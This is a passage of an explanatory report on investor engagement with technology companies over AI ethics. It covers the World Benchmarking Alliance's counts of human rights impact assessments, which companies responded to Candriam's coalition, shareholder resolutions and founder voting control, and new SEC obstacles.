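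Even then, only a large effect would be detectable, because with 44 companies in one group and 75 in the other, chance alone could produce a difference of about 12 percentage points. Both groups had also received WBA's own letters, so the comparison would measure only what investors added to those letters. The coalition could still try this with the 123 companies that had no qualifying principles in January 2026.

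## Why did so few companies assess human rights impacts, and how far can investors push them?

In January 2026, the World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) found that none of the 200 companies in its benchmark had shown evidence of a comprehensive human rights impact assessment (HRIA) of its AI. In September 2024, it had counted 16 companies with HRIAs. The fall to zero is probably due to a stricter test, but the number was low under the old test too. Many companies doubt that the subject concerns them, and investors have little power over the largest ones.

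| Companies that, according to WBA, | September 2023 | September 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| had AI principles | 52 | 71 | 77 |
| mentioned human rights in them | 31 | 38 | 41 |
| explained how they apply them | 8 | 29 | |
| had a committee overseeing AI ethics | 19 | 41 | |
| explained how they govern AI | | | 24 |
| carried out HRIAs of AI | 6 | 16 | 0 |

Between 2023 and 2024, the number of companies with principles rose by 19, but the number whose principles mention human rights rose by only seven. The share of companies with principles that mention human rights therefore fell from 60% to 53%, where it has stayed.

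The two rows on governance measure different things, so they do not show a decline. The 2024 row counts companies that had a committee, while the 2026 row counts those that disclosed how they govern AI. When the World Benchmarking Alliance published the count of 41 committees, it said more research was needed to tell which were effective and which existed only on paper.

### Did a stricter test cause the fall to zero?

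In 2023, the World Benchmarking Alliance gave credit to companies that considered the effects of AI as part of a structured human rights impact assessment. A general human rights study that included AI as one topic could apparently pass. Six companies passed, but the columns in the company table appear to be misaligned, so only Deutsche Telekom, Microsoft and Telefónica, which met every element, can be identified with certainty.

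The 2026 test is much stricter. According to the research guidance on Wikirate, general human rights checks no longer count. A company must describe the scope, the people affected and the risks to them, and must also show that it consults stakeholders and monitors the effects throughout the AI system's life.

If the test had not changed, all 16 companies would have had to stop their HRIAs or remove the evidence within 16 months, which is very unlikely. The change is easy to miss because the World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) describes the element in a single line of its published methodology. In its January 2026 article, WBA mentions "strengthened assessment criteria" but not the earlier count of 16. WBA could settle this by also scoring companies on the old test.

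Microsoft has published detailed findings from one HRIA, so the same article's introduction overstates the case when it says that no company discloses the results of its HRIAs.

### Why companies carry out so few HRIAs

In 2024, the World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) called the lack of clear guidelines for human rights impact assessments of AI a major obstacle. Jan Rydzak, who led WBA's work on digital technology, said in ESG Investor's *WBA Sharpens Ethical AI Focus* that many investors were also "not quite sure what to ask of companies".

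Missing guidance cannot be the whole explanation, because companies also neglect older and better-understood subjects. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *2026 Benchmark Hub* (2026) covers 2,000 large companies in many industries, and fewer than 10% of them assess human rights risks in their supply chains.

Some companies do similar work under another name. SAP requires an ethics assessment of every AI project and has reviewed about 1,500 cases in recent years, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance. Nokia logs its AI research projects and brings in a human rights expert when its screening flags a risk. These reviews may prevent harm, but the public cannot check their findings.

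Other companies told investors that they had little to assess. Many said they made only limited use of AI in their internal operations. One semiconductor company said its role was to provide energy efficiency, performance and reliability to the companies that develop algorithms. Chip makers had told Candriam much the same in 2022. A large cloud company said it avoided "controversial" uses such as biometrics, even as it bought several AI businesses.

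WBA points out that Nvidia and Qualcomm also design chips and have detailed AI policies. But it concedes that the relevance of AI ethics "can be difficult to evidence" for companies that make equipment for chip factories. Those companies have a point, because an HRIA of software that calibrates a factory machine would probably reveal much less than one of facial recognition sold to the police.

### How shareholders obtained Microsoft's HRIA

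The HRIA that comes closest to WBA's new standard is the one Microsoft commissioned after shareholders complained that the company's work with certain government agencies was inconsistent with its own policies.

The shareholders complained about particular customers and products. Microsoft could more easily have satisfied a general request to "assess the human rights impact of AI" with a vague statement. The shareholders could also quote the company's own policies, which is some evidence that published principles are useful even if they change little by themselves.

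The World Benchmarking Alliance attributes the request to "a group of shareholders" and does not credit the coalition. The HRIA also covers only technology licensed to law enforcement agencies, not all of Microsoft's AI. WBA does not explain why it only "comes close" to the new standard, but one possible reason is that a single study is not continuous monitoring.

### Who answered the investors?

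The World Benchmarking Alliance counts Alphabet and Amazon among the 52 companies that responded to the coalition, although neither went beyond a "cursory acknowledgment". It lists Apple, Meta and Nvidia among the 25 that never answered.

WBA counts 31 companies that agreed to meet, but its industry totals add up to 41. It describes 15 of 20 telecoms operators, 16 of 20 electronics companies and 10 of 17 software companies as willing to talk. Some of the extra ten may have answered in writing.

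Of the five largest technology companies, only Microsoft took an active part. It shared detailed information and gave investors access to its Chief Responsible AI Officer. Companies outside the United States, such as Alibaba and Tencent, were generally more responsive than American ones.

Apple, Meta and Nvidia did give WBA feedback on its benchmark research, which covers more than AI. Unlike a private meeting with investors, giving feedback can improve a company's public score.

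Candriam's size also limits its influence over the largest companies. Nvidia's market value passed USD 5 trillion in 2025, and Candriam managed EUR 163 billion at the end of that year. Even if Candriam had put all of that money into Nvidia, it would have owned only about 4% of the company.

### What can investors do when a company will not talk?

WBA recommends that investors approach boards directly, name companies that do not respond, and file shareholder resolutions where there is clear evidence of risk or harm. WBA itself named non-responding companies in December 2025, when it published its company-by-company annex. The annex is useful but puts little pressure on Alphabet and Amazon because it lists them as having responded.

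Investors can also vote against directors, as Candriam did over climate change at 14 companies in 2025. Candriam has ten categories of votes that need special attention, including one on directors' accountability for climate and one on human rights in general, but none on AI.

According to Candriam, the coalition does not coordinate voting or investment decisions. Each of its 64 investors decides independently, so a company that ignores the coalition does not face a united vote.

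Candriam has supported most resolutions on AI. Its *2024 Annual Voting Report* (2025) explains why it backed a request for Apple to report on its use of AI. Candriam argued that regulation usually arrives several years after a new technology, and that the most transparent companies also tend to have the best ethical practices. Apple's existing guidelines did not specifically address the harm that AI could cause.

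In 2025, Candriam voted on 20 resolutions about data security, privacy and AI, up from six in 2024, and supported 18 of them. Candriam did not say how many of the 20 concerned AI. The AI resolutions at Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet all failed. Candriam wrote that the level of support "sent a clear signal" to boards, but it did not give the percentages.

Support for resolutions of this kind appears to be falling. In 2025, Candriam backed 76 environmental and social resolutions that it considered highly sensitive. Of the 67 whose results it knew, none passed and 17 (25%) received at least a fifth of the vote. In 2024, two of 236 such resolutions passed, and another 102 (43%) received at least a fifth of the vote. Most shareholder resolutions in the United States are only requests, so boards can legally ignore them even if they pass.

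Filing a resolution is a stronger step than voting for one, and can work before any vote. In 2024, Candriam and other investors filed a climate resolution at a large European bank and withdrew it after the bank improved its climate strategy. None of the resolutions Candriam lists as co-filed in 2024 or 2025 concerned AI.

Two other coalition members have gone further. SHARE, a Canadian organisation that represents investors, and Parnassus Investments filed a resolution at Alphabet with PFA Pension (SHARE, 2026). They asked the board to make its audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI, including risks to human rights (PRI, *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*).

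Two more members, EdenTree and Thematics, said publicly that they would support a resolution on human rights in Alphabet's advertising business, listed in PRI's *AI impact on Human Rights Assessment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*.

Investors usually sell their shares only as a last resort. Candriam removed a carmaker from its most sustainable funds over forced labour, but it does not report a similar decision over AI. An investor that sells gives up its votes, and the buyer may care less about human rights.

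### Why resolutions fail at founder-controlled companies

At some technology companies, the founders hold a larger share of the votes than of the business. If a company has 900 ordinary shares with one vote each and 100 founders' shares with ten votes each, the founders own 10% of the company but control 1,000 of its 1,900 votes, or 53%.

If the holders of 40% of the ordinary shares support a resolution and everybody else votes against it, it gets 360 votes, or 19%. Even if all the ordinary shareholders supported it, it would get 47% and fail.

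Alphabet's Class B shares carry ten votes each, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training certificates. PRI's *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation* records 9.30% support for an Alphabet resolution asking for an outside assessment of how to limit false information from generative AI. If Alphabet's votes were divided as in the example, and the founders cast all their votes against the resolution, about 20% of the other votes supported it.

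Another resolution asked Alphabet how it would meet its climate commitments despite AI's energy demand. It received 7.35% of the vote in 2026, according to PRI's *Enhanced Disclosure of Climate Transition Plans*. That is about 16% of the outside votes, on the same assumptions. Shareholders also filed versions at Amazon and Meta. Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026) reported that all three companies recommended voting against the resolutions, arguing that they already published relevant information.

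Founder control only partly explains why AI resolutions fail. They also failed at Microsoft, which has no special founders' shares. Most of its shareholders either trust the board on AI or do not think these resolutions are the right remedy.

### New obstacles in the United States

A company that wanted to keep a resolution off the ballot used to ask staff at the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to confirm that they would not object. In November 2025, the SEC said its staff would stop answering almost all such requests for the 2026 season. Candriam warned that some companies might become more willing to exclude resolutions without waiting for the regulator's view.

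In January 2026, Amazon told a group of investors that it would leave their resolution on workers' freedom of association off the ballot, according to the *Responsible Investments Report 2025* of one of those investors. That resolution did not concern AI, and shareholders still voted on some AI resolutions in 2026, such as the one on AI and energy at Alphabet.

The number of environmental and social resolutions had already begun to fall. Candriam voted on 46.7% fewer in 2025 than in 2024. It attributed the drop partly to SEC staff letting companies exclude more resolutions, and partly to investors filing fewer after the political climate changed and ExxonMobil had a legal dispute with two investor groups.

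Because of the regulatory environment in the United States, Candriam expects a larger share of its engagement in 2026 to go to Asia and selected emerging markets, where it finds companies more open to practical discussion. That may be a sensible use of a five-person team, but it could reduce pressure on the American companies that control much of the world's AI infrastructure.

### Criticisms of investor engagement

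Disclosure can be a poor guide to conduct. For example, Palantir published AI principles in 2023 and answered the coalition's investors, so WBA counts it as both an adopter and a responder. Palantir also sells software to armed forces, which human rights groups object to, and neither count measures how its customers use the software.

The problem extends beyond AI. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *What do three recent corporate human rights benchmarks tell us* (2026) lists "a concerning gap between policy and practice" at American companies as a key finding. The coalition's best reply is that it now asks for human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) as well as principles. A thorough HRIA of Palantir's military products would have to identify the people affected and the risks to them, whereas a company can publish principles without doing so.

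The World Benchmarking Alliance reports that Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme that scores technology companies on users' rights, has warned of a possible "ceiling of transparency". Companies would disclose what is easy to disclose and then stop, however long investors keep asking. But Ranking Digital Rights has also found that large technology companies are adopting more detailed policies on their algorithms. Its criticism is aimed at companies, and investors use its index in their own engagement. No prominent critic appears to have examined Candriam's AI engagement directly.

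Shareholder engagement also has little influence over developers that raise their money privately, as OpenAI did when it built ChatGPT. OpenAI is not on WBA's list of companies the coalition approached. WBA suggests that investors in listed companies could advise campaigns aimed at AI start-ups. Investors could also press the listed companies that finance and host AI developers, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, but only Microsoft has been willing to talk.

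Investors also profit when AI companies grow, so they have a reason to avoid demands that would reduce sales. None of the coalition's four demands would necessarily require a company to give up a profitable product. Candriam answers that good governance protects long-term value. Abuses can lead to lawsuits and fines, but the argument is weak when an abuse is profitable and the victims cannot sue. Candriam was bolder in 2022, when it asked companies to stop selling facial recognition to the police.

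Finally, laws may achieve more than investors can, because a company can ignore an investor's request for an assessment much more easily than a legal duty to carry one out. In its work on forced labour, Candriam describes the US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act as the most effective of the recent laws, because customs officers have used it to stop thousands of shipments. In 2024, the World Benchmarking Alliance expected the EU's AI Act to require fundamental rights impact assessments for high-risk systems from 2026.

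The World Benchmarking Alliance says in *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026) that the future of AI governance depends not only on regulation but also on companies' conduct and investors' ability to hold them accountable. Investors can be useful where the law does not apply. Critics say some platforms apply weaker protections for generative AI outside certain jurisdictions, especially the EU. Shareholders own part of the whole company, so they can ask it to apply its European safeguards everywhere.
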